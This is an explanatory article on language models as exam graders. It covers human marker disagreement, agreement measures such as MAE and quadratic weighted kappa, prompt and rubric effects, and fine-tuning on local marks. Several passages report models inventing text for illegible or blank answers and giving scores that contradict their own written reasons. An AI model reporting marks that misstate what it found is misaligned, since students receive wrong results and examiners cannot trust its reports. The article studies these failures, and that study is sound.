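# Language models as graders in high-stakes assessment, and the role of human oversight

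## Grading, its stakes and how agreement is measured

Grading means judging a piece of student work against a standard and recording the result as a number or category. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now appear to do much the same. Given an exam question, a student's answer and written criteria, they produce a mark and a paragraph of reasons within seconds. How far anyone should rely on that mark depends on what it is used to decide and on how well people grade, which is less well than most students suppose.

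An assessment is high-stakes when its result decides something important for the person who takes it, such as passing a course, a degree class or admission to a university. A mark is the number that one answer or script receives, and a grade is the band that the marks lead to. Usually only the grade counts afterwards, so the harm from a wrong mark depends heavily on how close the script is to a grade boundary. A script in the middle of a band can lose two or three marks and keep its grade, but a single mark can change the grade of a script at the edge. Tes, a British magazine for teachers, describes a student in England whose college place depends on getting a 4 rather than a 3 in GCSE English, an exam that pupils take at about 16. Unreliable marking also gives a 4 to some students who arguably earned a 3.

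Students can challenge a result. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found a marking error in 198,880 (38.8%) of the 513,045 exam components they checked after England's summer 2025 school exams. Schools tend to request reviews where they suspect a mistake, so this figure doesn't show the error rate for all papers.

Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exam regulator Ofqual, describes qualifications as a kind of social contract in which students take standardised tests on the promise that employers and universities will honour the results. She draws on earlier work by Paul Newton, who observed that the public tolerates random marking error much more readily than error that looks like partiality. A tired examiner's mistakes are almost fair, in the sense that they could affect anyone, but a grader that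 consistently undermarks one kind of student is unfair even if its average error is smaller.

### What graders mark, and with what

Williamson sorts marking tasks by their rubric, the written criteria for awarding marks, which English exam boards call a mark scheme. An objective scheme gives a single right answer. A points-based scheme lists elements that deserve credit, and the marker counts how many are present. A levels-based scheme describes several levels of performance, and the marker picks the level that fits best and then a mark within it. Nearly all the academic judgement in objective marking goes into writing the question and the scheme, whereas in levels-based marking a good deal of it happens while the marker is reading.

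Short answers, of up to two or three sentences, often come with a points-based scheme. The grader has to recognise a correct idea in all the ways students express it, including some that nobody foresaw. Essays usually need a levels-based scheme, and two essays can both earn 24 out of 40 for quite different strengths. A mathematical proof may take a route that the instructor never considered, and an early slip may ruin everything after it or leave most of it sound, so the grader has to follow the argument line by line. A computer can run code, so automatic tests can check its output. However, these tests give no marks to a nearly correct program that crashes on a missing bracket, and they do not measure whether another programmer could read the code.

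Besides the rubric, a grader often has a reference solution, which is the instructor's model answer. It shows one good way to answer the question, whereas a rubric should cover all of them but rarely does. A stricter rubric makes graders more consistent, but Meadows and Billington (2005) point out in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* that it can also prevent them from rewarding a good answer that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

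Institutions have two main ways of catching an inaccurate mark before it reaches the student. In second marking, another person marks the same work, "blind" if that person cannot see the first mark. In moderation, someone checks a sample of marks across graders. If the marking has drifted from the standard, they adjust the marks or retrain the grader. The English exam boards do much of this checking by seeding. Senior examiners mark some responses in advance and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The marking software then mixes these responses into an examiner's queue, where they typically make up about 5% of the work. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones gets guidance or has to stop marking.

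The British government's *Review of double marking research* found strong evidence, in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s, that marking scripts twice is more reliable than marking them once, though few researchers have studied it since. Double marking is expensive, and most scripts in a national exam get one marker. Much of the interest in language models as graders comes from the hope that they could provide a cheap second marking.

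### The roles a model can take

A model can take four roles in this process. As sole grader, it sets the mark and no person looks at the answer. Ofqual does not allow this in the qualifications it regulates. As first grader with human review, it proposes a mark for every answer, and a person then checks all of them, a sample, or only those that a rule selects. As second grader, it marks in parallel with the instructor, whose mark stands unless the two marks differ so much that someone rereads the answer. As checker, it might flag unusual answers or an examiner who has grown harsher over the week, without necessarily proposing its own mark.

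Williamson lists several trade-offs in this choice. If a person reviews every machine mark, the exam board saves no effort, and the reviewer is liable to anchor on the mark they have been shown. If people mark only the flagged answers, students in the same exam face slightly different standards, unless the question is purely objective. Parallel marking avoids the anchoring, but it requires someone competent to weigh the two marks when they conflict. Some testing programmes go further and average the human and machine marks, so the machine's mark counts directly towards the result, unlike that of a second grader in the sense used here.

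Williamson cites a legal argument by Eric Tjong Tjin Tai that a system makes the decision whenever its output takes effect automatically, including when a person approves it without checking. By that test, a system labelled "first grader with human review" is the sole grader whenever the reviewer approves its grades without checking them.

### From Page's program to language models

Computers were marking essays long before language models existed. Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, argued in 1966 that a machine could do it, and by 1968 he had a working program, Project Essay Grade. Its basic method lasted for decades. People score a set of essays, and the program counts surface features such as the number of words or subordinate clauses. A statistical model then finds the weights that best reproduce the human scores and applies them to new essays. Computing was too expensive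 for Page's program to cover its costs, but by the end of the 1990s several companies sold such systems. The best known is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination for admission to graduate schools. Each essay in that exam received one score from e-rater and one from a person.

Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at MIT, became a sharp critic of these systems. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that they rely on numerical proxies for good writing, so a student can insert the proxies into prose that makes no sense. In 2014 he and a group of students built a program, BABEL, that did this. He reports on his web page, *BABEL Generator*, that every scoring system they tried, including e-rater, gave its gibberish consistently high scores. The ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an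 e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, responded with a filter that could flag BABEL's output without harming a large set of honest essays, but they conceded that BABEL was only one way of gaming the system. Perelman replied that they had solved a problem that did not exist, since BABEL was a research tool. He seems to have the stronger argument, because scoring systems still rely on the same proxies after a filter for one kind of nonsense is added.

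Language models removed the need to train a system for each question. A general-purpose model takes the rubric as part of its instructions and can apply it to a new question. This matters a great deal for university and school exams, where examiners write new questions every year and almost never test them in advance, so there are no marked answers to train on. The models also handle paraphrase far better than feature counts did. But Williamson notes that they lose two advantages of older feature-based engines, which give the same essay the same mark every time and let an expert trace how they reached it. A language model may give a different mark on a second run, and its stated reasons may not reflect how it produced the mark.

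### How far human graders disagree

In 1912 two American researchers, Starch and Elliott, gave copies of a single English paper to 142 English teachers and asked for a mark out of 100. The marks ran from 50 to 98. Meadows and Billington review nearly a century of such studies, and the disagreement persists throughout, although the later results are less extreme. In a 1969 report for the British National Union of Students, five markers read essays by 50 candidates, and their marks for the same script differed by an average of 19 points out of 100. Individual graders are not especially consistent either. When readers at California State University used a six-point scale to score the same two essays a year apart, they repeated their earlier score only 20% of the time.

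Recent work on language models in university marking draws on two British studies of agreement between human markers. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory units of psychology degrees (Dracup, 1997), and of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of examiners marking university exam answers blind (Laming, 1990). A correlation of 1 means two markers' scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

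Meadows and Billington also report results that those ranges omit. Laming's range of 0.47 to 0.72 comes from one year of the exam. In the other year, the correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.37, and he concluded that such imprecise marking could not support the degree classes students received. In Dracup's study, correlations were lower for the optional units, which had fewer students, than for the compulsory ones. But when he averaged each student's marks across all units, the correlation between the two sets of markers was 0.93, and he judged the final degree classes adequately reliable.

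Averaging over many questions reduces random marking error but not systematic error. Suppose an exam has $n$ questions worth equal marks, and the marker's error on each has mean $b$ and standard deviation $s$. If the errors are independent, the error on the whole exam has mean $nb$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{n}$. As a share of the total marks, the random part shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so on sixteen questions it falls to a quarter, while the systematic part stays the same. A student whose work is marked by many people benefits from this cancelling, but when one model marks every answer, its errors cancel only to the extent that they vary from answer to answer. Some do not vary, such as a tendency to pull all marks towards the middle.

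How closely markers agree depends greatly on the subject and the type of question. Meadows and Billington report that when examiners re-marked school mathematics papers from 1977, their marks correlated with the originals at between 0.98 and 1.00. For papers from a 1976 English A level (the exam taken at about 18), the correlations were between 0.73 and 0.85. Markers sometimes disagree even on small, closely defined questions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), three markers at Durham University scored 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions, most of them worth one or two marks. All three agreed on 76.7% of the answers.

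The largest body of evidence comes from the seeding system. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) used about 16.4 million marking events from the summer 2017 exams in England to estimate the probability that a candidate received the definitive grade, meaning the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have produced. For whole qualifications, this probability ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one combining English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification.

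If a marker's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 marks, a script that deserves to be 1 mark above a grade boundary has about a 40% chance of falling below it, while a script that deserves to be 8 marks above has about a 2% chance. The average for a whole subject is therefore a poor guide to the chance for most individual scripts. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That's the good news…* (2019), published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI, plots the same effect for history, where the average chance of receiving the definitive grade was about 56%, or 62% for the AS level (a half-length A level) alone.

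"Wrong" in that title is a bit strong, since it means different from the definitive grade. Rhead and colleagues say that some answers have more than one legitimate mark, but the boards record only one, so a different but defensible mark counts as wrong. If the data allowed for other legitimate marks, the probabilities would be somewhat higher.

### Measuring agreement

To compare a model with a human grader, let $h_i$ be the human mark and $m_i$ the model's mark for answer $i$, out of $n$ answers. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap, whichever way it goes, and the bias is the average gap with its sign kept, so that a positive bias means a lenient model:

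$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i-h_i| \qquad\qquad \text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i-h_i)$$

Rank agreement is about order alone. Spearman's correlation replaces each mark by its rank in the class and compares the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$ and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (exactly reversed).

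Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement one would expect by chance. Let $O_{ab}$ be the share of answers to which the model gave mark $a$ and the human mark $b$. Let $E_{ab}$ be the share one would expect if both graders kept their usual mix of marks but someone shuffled which answer got which. Each disagreement counts by its square, so a gap of 20 weighs four times as much as a gap of 10:

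$$\text{QWK}=1-\frac{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,E_{ab}} = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared gap}}{\text{Var}(h)+\text{Var}(m)+\text{Bias}^2}$$

The right-hand form is easier to compute by hand. Var is the variance, the average squared distance of a grader's marks from that grader's mean. A QWK of 1 means the graders gave identical marks, and 0 means they agreed no better than if the marks had been shuffled.

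Now take five answers and three imaginary models.

| Grader | Marks | MAE | Bias | Spearman | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | | | | |
| Model A | 52, 56, 60, 64, 68 | 7.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Model B | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 5 | +5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Model C | 60, 50, 40, 80, 70 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Model A's gaps are +12, +6, 0, −6 and −12, so the mean squared gap is 72. The variance is 200 for the human marks and 32 for the model's, so the QWK is 1 − 72/(200 + 32) = 0.69.

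Model A has zero bias and perfect rank agreement, but it marks weak students too generously and strong students too harshly, and these errors cancel in the average. Under British degree classes, where 70 earns a First, 60 an upper second, 50 a lower second and 40 a Third, its marks change the class of three of the five students. The weakest student moves up, and both students who earned Firsts lose them.

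Only Model B has a bias, and by luck its five extra marks did not change any student's class. If the human marks had been 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85, the same bias would have lifted three of the five students into a higher class. A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it, in this case by subtracting 5. Model A's marks could also be corrected by stretching them away from the middle by a factor of 2.5, but real marks contain noise, which the stretching would also magnify.

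No such adjustment corrects Model C's marks. It gives the answer worth 40 a 60 and the answer worth 60 a 40, but its marks as a whole have exactly the same mean and spread as the human's, so comparing only the two distributions would not reveal the errors. Yeadon and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a marker returns 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 in reverse order and so matches the distribution perfectly with a Spearman correlation of −1. A grader who gave every script 60 would have the same MAE as Model C, 12, and a QWK of 0. Model C gets only two degree classes wrong, compared with Model A's three, but it is two classes out each time.

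QWK does best in this comparison, but it depends on how spread out the marks are. If Model B gave its usual 5 extra marks to every student in a class whose human marks were 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64, its MAE would still be 5, but its QWK would drop from 0.94 to 0.39. Spread also varies between real courses. In the assignments that Corsi and colleagues collected, the standard deviation of human marks was 11.2 at Manchester Metropolitan University and 6.8 at Nottingham. A lower QWK in one department than another may therefore reflect a narrower spread of marks rather than a worse model.

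Many studies also report plain percentage agreement, which can be high even when correlation is low. Meadows and Billington cite a demonstration that two judges can agree on 96% of cases and still correlate at only 0.39, which can happen when nearly all the work gets the same score. All these measures are also averages. An MAE of 5 might mean that each student's mark is off by 5, or that one student in ten is 50 marks out and the rest are exactly right. That difference matters in a high-stakes exam, so studies also need to report the share of large errors.

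### The human benchmark

These numbers are hard to interpret without a human benchmark, which is how far two human graders differ on the same work. A model that differs from the instructor by 6 marks on average is doing well if a colleague would differ by 8, but badly if a colleague would differ by 2. A fair comparison uses the same answers, rubric and measure for both pairs of graders. Researchers often cannot make this comparison because they lack a second human mark. Each assignment in the corpus of Corsi and colleagues, for example, has a single moderated mark, so they had to take their benchmark from the studies published in 1990 and 1997, which covered other students and exams.

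Random error in human marks also limits how closely any grader can correlate with them. In the standard model of test theory, an observed mark is a true score plus random error. If two equally noisy markers correlate at $r$, a grader who gave every answer its true score would correlate with either of them at only $\sqrt{r}$. With $r$ at 0.47, the bottom of both British ranges, that limit is 0.69. A model that correlated with one marker at 0.6 would then agree with that marker better than the second marker does. The model might be closer to the true scores than either marker, or it might have picked up a habit that both markers share, and the correlation is not enough to tell which.

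Meadows and Billington describe experiments in which teachers gave higher marks to essays in neat handwriting, and others in which an average essay scored lower after a run of good essays than after a run of poor ones. A model trained or tuned to match human marks can reproduce these biases and agree more closely with those marks as a result. Using the definitive marks from a seeding system doesn't remove the problem, because a definitive mark is usually the view of one or more senior examiners. Rhead and colleagues allow that when most examiners settle on a different mark, the definitive mark may be the wrong one.

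Agreement can also come about for the wrong reasons. As Corsi and colleagues put it, two assessors can reach the same mark while weighing entirely different evidence. For years, essay-scoring programs agreed with human graders by rewarding length and vocabulary, which tend to accompany good writing when students aren't writing to game the score. That association can break once students know what earns marks. Because a grader can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, assessment researchers separate reliability (whether the same work gets the same mark again) from validity (whether the mark reflects what the assessment is supposed to measure).

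Williamson sets out four claims someone might make about a machine's marks: that they predict what a human would have given, that they complement human marks by being better at some things and worse at others, that they replicate human marking, including its faults, or that they improve on it. Agreement statistics alone support only the first claim. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as expert review of the answers where model and human differ most, or separate checks on different groups of students. According to the testing literature she reviews, a machine that sets the mark alone needs much more of this evidence than one that checks a human's mark.

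## How a language model turns an answer into a mark

A language model writes text a few characters at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. It marks an answer by writing a number after a long prompt. Ordinary software prepares the student's answer, assembles the prompt, extracts the number from the reply and adds up the marks across questions. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong mark.

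### Reading the answer

Handwritten answers need much more preparation than typed essays. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) describes a system tried on 1,752 scripts from the June 2026 mathematics entrance exam for civil engineering at UCLouvain, a Belgian university. The software cuts each scanned page along fixed rectangles, then gives the model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, one picture containing the printed question and the answer space. If a student crosses out the work and continues in the margin, the model marks only part of the answer. Schaus and Ronval suggest sending a script to a human when it refers the reader to another page or receives an unexpected zero.

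Older systems convert handwriting to text and then mark the text, so a misread symbol counts as the student's error. Newer ones read and mark in one step, but they still misread. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested three models on photographed work from two university courses. For the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, 87% of disagreements with instructors came from misreading the page and the rest from misapplying the rubric. On the two questions from supervised exams, misreading accounted for 71% and 75% of disagreements. Blurred and rotated photographs caused much of the misreading. The model sometimes filled in an illegible passage with invented text that resembled the reference solution, and gave credit for it.

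*Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) reports rare cases of a model inventing an answer to a question the student had left blank. The system, used at the University of Ljubljana, now first checks which questions have an answer and gives the others zero, whatever the grading model writes.

Code can also lose information before it reaches the model. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested models as graders on two programming exams at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Their software sent each program as plain text without its output, and nobody ran the code, so the model had to work out from the text alone whether the program worked.

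### Building the prompt

The KAUST prompt contains the question, the rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines, a breakdown of the marks for each part, the student's answer, and a sentence telling the model what sort of grader to be. On the first exam, the prompt was about 22,000 characters long, and most of it was the same for every student. Some systems also add course material. Text in a student's answer can itself influence the model's mark.

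Instructors often write rubrics as brief reminders for colleagues who already know the course. Schaus and Ronval had a model expand their rubrics into explicit statements, each worth a positive number of marks, and then adjusted the wording using four or five scripts per question. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a similar method in which a model drafts the rubric from the reference solution and an older rubric, and a person edits it lightly.

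This preparation seems to matter more than the choice of grading model. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of how to turn exams into tests for AI systems, small models with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive models. Without the rubric, scores were higher and differed more between models. But this finding may not fully apply to students' work. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that all four models they tested marked machine-written solutions to school mathematics problems more accurately than students' solutions to the same problems.

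The reference solution mostly guards against generous marking. When Perš and colleagues removed it, GPT-5.2's bias rose from 0.2 to 6.4 marks out of 100, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.3 to 8.0. They used only one short quiz from a course of about 15 students, but the same happened in the much larger KAUST study with Flash-Lite, the cheapest Google model tested. On the first exam, marked out of 35, Flash-Lite's marks were on average 1.78 too low with the solution and 3.30 too high without it, and its MAE rose from 3.34 to 4.13. On the second exam, marked out of about 65, its MAE rose from 7.53 to 12.46.

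A reference solution can also make marks less accurate. On the first exam, removing it lowered the MAE of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), from 7.49 to 3.12. With the solution, the model had often taken off marks for harmless differences, such as different variable names. On the second exam, removing the solution barely changed this model's MAE (4.57 to 4.73). *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports a similar problem with proofs, where the grading model sometimes gave lower marks to students whose approach differed from the instructor's. Schaus and Ronval sensibly instruct the model in their prompt to accept any mathematically equivalent method, but they did not test how much this helps.

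### Writing the reasons and the score

A single overall number gives a reader little to check. Schaus and Ronval therefore ask the model for a true-or-false decision on each statement in the rubric. One of their questions, worth 8 marks, asks for all real solutions of

$$\sin^2(4x)+\cos^4(2x)=1$$

The rubric gives 2 marks for applying the double-angle formula, 2 for factorising the equation into $\sin^2(2x)\,[3\cos^2(2x)-1]=0$, 1.5 for solving the first factor, 2 for solving the second, and 0.5 for stating the solution set properly. The sample answer, generated to protect students' privacy, goes from $\cos^2(2x)=\tfrac13$ to $\cos(2x)=\tfrac{\sqrt3}{3}$ and omits the negative root. The model marked the rubric's fourth statement false and the others true, and the software added up the marks for the true statements to give 6 out of 8. The model's written explanation correctly identifies the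 missing root.

Each piece of text depends on what came before, so the order of the output matters. Schaus and Ronval's format puts the written justification first and the true-or-false decisions last. In the KAUST study, letting Flash-Lite reason before it answered cut its MAE on the first exam from 3.34 to 2.05, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

But a model's score can still contradict its explanation. Habibullah and colleagues read two open-weight models' explanations for answers the models had scored zero when instructed to grade harshly. In 20% of these cases for one model and 43% for the other, the explanation included partial marks. In one case, both human graders had given the answer 12 out of 12 and the model's explanation listed parts worth 10 marks, but the model scored it 0. Software can prevent this by calculating the score from the marks for each part, as Schaus and Ronval's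 does.

Splitting a score into parts does not guarantee separate judgements, though. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that, in a software engineering course, three models' scores for different aspects of an answer largely reflected one overall impression. A low score for one aspect was therefore poor evidence of a weakness in that aspect.

Models also differ from instructors on how many marks to deduct for an error. In the proof-based courses, the model often found the same mistake as the teaching assistants but placed it in a lower category of the rubric. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark was off by at least two marks. In the largest group (26), the model had also misjudged how serious an error was, but often in the student's favour, by giving partial credit after a calculation error for reasoning that wasn't there.

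The same script can also get a different mark on another run. Schaus and Ronval had a language model mark 435 geometry scripts four times each. About half got the same total every time, while 23 (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others, nearly all of them close to the pass mark. Turning down the setting that controls randomness does not always prevent this. With the setting at its lowest value, Flash-Lite repeated every mark on the first KAUST exam, but only 59.3% of them on the second.

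### Adding up the marks

Ordinary software should calculate the final total, because it makes no arithmetic mistakes. Perš and colleagues also require the total in each report to equal the sum of its parts, so that a program can check the report.

An exam total can hide errors on individual questions. On the first KAUST exam, Flash-Lite's marks were on average 0.28 too low on the first question, 2.12 too low on the second and 0.63 too high on the third. These errors partly cancelled, leaving the total 1.78 marks too low on average.

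Marking each question separately works badly when one answer builds on another. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) describes exams in which the output of one task is the input of the next. A student who makes one mistake but works correctly from it can lose marks on every later task. In the proof-based courses, two groups of human assistants agreed on the quality of 93% of solutions to one late subproblem, but the model agreed with either group on only 33%. Including the student's earlier answers in the prompt should help, although, according to the Linux study, a human marker also interprets what the student was trying to do.

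Sometimes the model returns no usable mark. When Habibullah and colleagues added worked examples to Flash-Lite's prompt on the second exam, grading failed for 334 of 1,038 students. Human graders gave these students an average of 32.8, compared with 28.0 for the rest. A system that recorded each failed call as a zero would have seriously understated their marks.

### One strict sentence

The KAUST study, from September 2026, shows how much a small change to the prompt can matter. Its first exam, in computer vision, had 570 students and three main questions worth 35 marks in total. Twenty graders worked in ten fixed pairs, and both members of a pair marked each script independently. The researchers compared the models' marks with the average of the pair's marks. They tested 171 configurations (combinations of model, prompt and settings), of which 33 used closed models from Google, OpenAI and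 Anthropic and 138 used 17 open-weight models.

The best configuration was Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt to act as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". It had a mean absolute error of 1.64 and almost no bias, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61 on average.

The researchers then replaced that sentence with a harsher instruction. They called the model a "HARSH teaching assistant", told it to give the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." An instructor might plausibly write this. With this instruction, 14 of the 17 open-weight models no longer had an MAE below 8, which is what the researchers treat as usable. Three of them gave zero to nearly everyone. The closed models became harsher but stayed in the usable range.

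The second exam, in machine learning, came from another course at the same university. Its 1,038 students also had two human marks each, and the researchers ran 162 configurations on it. The table gives the MAE for some of the models.

| Grader | Exam 1 (of 35), neutral | Exam 1, strict | Exam 2 (of about 65), neutral | Exam 2, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
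| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.09 | 7.32 | 5.40 | 5.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.14 | 9.82 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 | 14.91 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | 13.16 | 29.58 |
| Two humans, against each other | 2.61 | | 5.13 | |

On this exam, the strict instruction made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and seven better. Four of the ten fell outside the usable range, which the researchers had widened in proportion to the larger human disagreement. The other seven improved because they had been too generous under the neutral prompt. Qwen3-Coder-30B, for example, had given 10.4 marks too many on average, and the strict instruction happened to cancel most of that. An instructor who tested the instruction only on this second exam could conclude that it makes Qwen3-Coder-30B more accurate,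 then use it on the first exam and get badly wrong marks.

The two sentences about withholding credit caused most of the added error. Changing "harsh" to "fair" but keeping those sentences left Mistral Small's MAE at 25.05 on the first exam, whereas adding "harsh" to the neutral prompt without them gave 4.23. The ban on partial credit by itself stopped Mistral Small and Llama from grading. It also depended on whether the code ran, which no model could check.

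The researchers suspected that the ban conflicted with the rubric, which awards marks for parts of a task. If so, removing the breakdown of marks from the prompt should have helped, but on the first exam it made the results worse for all five models they tried. The cause remains unknown. When asked about one rubric item at a time, three of the four models tested stayed outside the usable range. Model size did not predict how badly a model was affected. Many of the open-weight models date from 2024 or early 2025, but Qwen3-Coder-Next, from 2026, also left the range on the first exam.

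Milder changes in severity matter too. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) used six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to mark about 28 discrete mathematics exams. An instruction to be more generous with partial credit lowered the MAE of all six. However, they wrote it after seeing that the models marked this exam too harshly with the first prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. The instruction didn't always improve how the models ranked the students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the MAE of the total fell from 12.66 to 8.00, but the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

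### What beating the human benchmark means

The MAE of 2.61 is the gap between two individual graders, each with their own random error. The model's MAE of 1.64 is its gap from the average of those graders, and averaging cancels part of their error. The lower figure therefore doesn't by itself show that the model grades much better than a person.

To see how much this helps the model, suppose that each human mark has an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the model's mark has one with variance $\tau^2$. Then

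$$\text{Var}(h_1-h_2)=2\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Var}\!\left(m-\frac{h_1+h_2}{2}\right)=\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

If the model is exactly as noisy as a human ($\tau=\sigma$), the second variance is three quarters of the first. If the errors are also normally distributed and unbiased, the model's MAE would be $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 87%, of the human MAE. On the first KAUST exam, that is 2.26, compared with the human benchmark of 2.61. A third human no better than the first two would therefore appear to beat the benchmark, and a model could match it with errors 22% larger than a human's.

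Habibullah and colleagues use a fairer comparison, which they call a paired third-grader test. For each student $i$ they calculate

$$d_i=\frac{|m_i-h_{1i}|+|m_i-h_{2i}|}{2}-|h_{1i}-h_{2i}|$$

The paired test compares the model with each human separately. If the average of $d_i$ is below zero, the model differs from the humans less than they differ from each other. Gemini 3 Flash was on average 2.23 marks away from one grader and 1.92 from the other, which gives $d=-0.54$ (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.36), so it passes. GPT-5.5 with the neutral prompt had an MAE of 2.43, below the benchmark of 2.61 but above 2.26. Its $d$ was +0.19 (interval −0.02 to +0.41), so it was not statistically distinguishable from a human grader. Claude Opus 5 was clearly worse than a human on this exam, with a $d$ of +1.13. Six configurations met the simple benchmark on the full class, but only three did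 better than a human on the paired test.

Like any measure of agreement, the paired test cannot reveal a mistake that the model shares with both humans. The benchmark is also an average over pairs of graders who agreed to very different degrees. One pair differed by only 0.85 marks on average, while Gemini 3 Flash was 1.86 marks from the pair's mean on the same scripts. The model would have marked those students less consistently than their own graders did.

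The result is also specific to one exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Flash on the second exam, and the 17 open-weight models' errors on one exam were uncorrelated with their errors on the other. A department has to test a model on its own exam before relying on figures like these.

### Fine-tuning on local marks

The KAUST researchers also improved the open-weight models by fine-tuning them, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The examples were about 3,900 answers from both exams, with the average of the two human marks as the target. They trained five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and tested them on answers from 114 and 208 students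 that were kept out of the training.

After training, the five models' average mean absolute error (MAE) fell from 5.54 to 1.87 on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. Each model took the paired test on both exams, doing better than a human grader in nine of the ten cases and equally well in the tenth. Training also removed nearly all the effect of the strict instruction, which had previously raised one model's MAE by almost 20 marks. After training, none of three harsh instructions raised any model's MAE by more than 0.32, but a lenient instruction still raised one model's by 1.81 on the second exam.

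The researchers had trained these models on hundreds of marked answers to the same questions used to test them. They also trained the models on one exam and tested them on the other, which is closer to the situation of an instructor with a new exam and no marked answers. The average MAE was then 3.57 on the first exam and 5.36 on the second. Both are far lower than without training, but still above the human figures for those students, 2.83 and 5.19. To get the full benefit, a course would first have to mark a large batch of scripts by hand, preferably twice. Fine-tuning on local marks could therefore suit a large course that reuses its questions, but it offers less to a small one that writes a new exam every year.

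### Keeping scripts apart

Schaus and Ronval's system and the KAUST system start fresh for every question and every student. But someone who grades in a chat window may paste in one script after another, so the earlier scripts and marks become part of the prompt for the next.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested how grading reports in the same conversation affects their marks. They collected 180 reports on research papers from a graduate software engineering course and used the first 50 for this test. Grok 4.1 Fast marked the reports independently, then in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and then in another in reverse order. They ran each version three times and averaged the marks.

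Marks from both conversations differed significantly from the independent marks (p < 0.001) but not from each other (p = 0.151). The ranking of the students also changed, so a student's place depended partly on which reports the model had read before. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the alphabetical conversation scored only 0.374 against independent marking and the reverse one 0.511. Separate independent runs on the full set of 180 reports had scored at least 0.67 against each other.

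Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the conversations moved the marks away from human standards, but the evidence is thin. Independent marking placed 41.67% of the reports with low human marks in its bottom fifth, compared with 33.33% and 25.00% for the conversations. Those percentages would fit five, four and three reports out of twelve. Zhou and colleagues found no simple pattern in how the marks drifted, and they tested the effect of conversation history on only one model.

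*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a related effect within a single student's exam. GPT-5.2 questioned students in a chat and updated its assessment after every turn. When the same model read the whole transcript afresh, it gave the top grade less often. The running assessment had apparently given students too much credit for points they made only after detailed follow-up questions.

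Zhou and colleagues advise a fresh session for each batch of scripts, but scripts within a batch would still affect one another. A fresh session for each script avoids this and takes little extra effort when software sends the prompts. Where questions build on one another, the session can include the student's own earlier answers, but not other students'.

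## Agreement with human graders on different kinds of work

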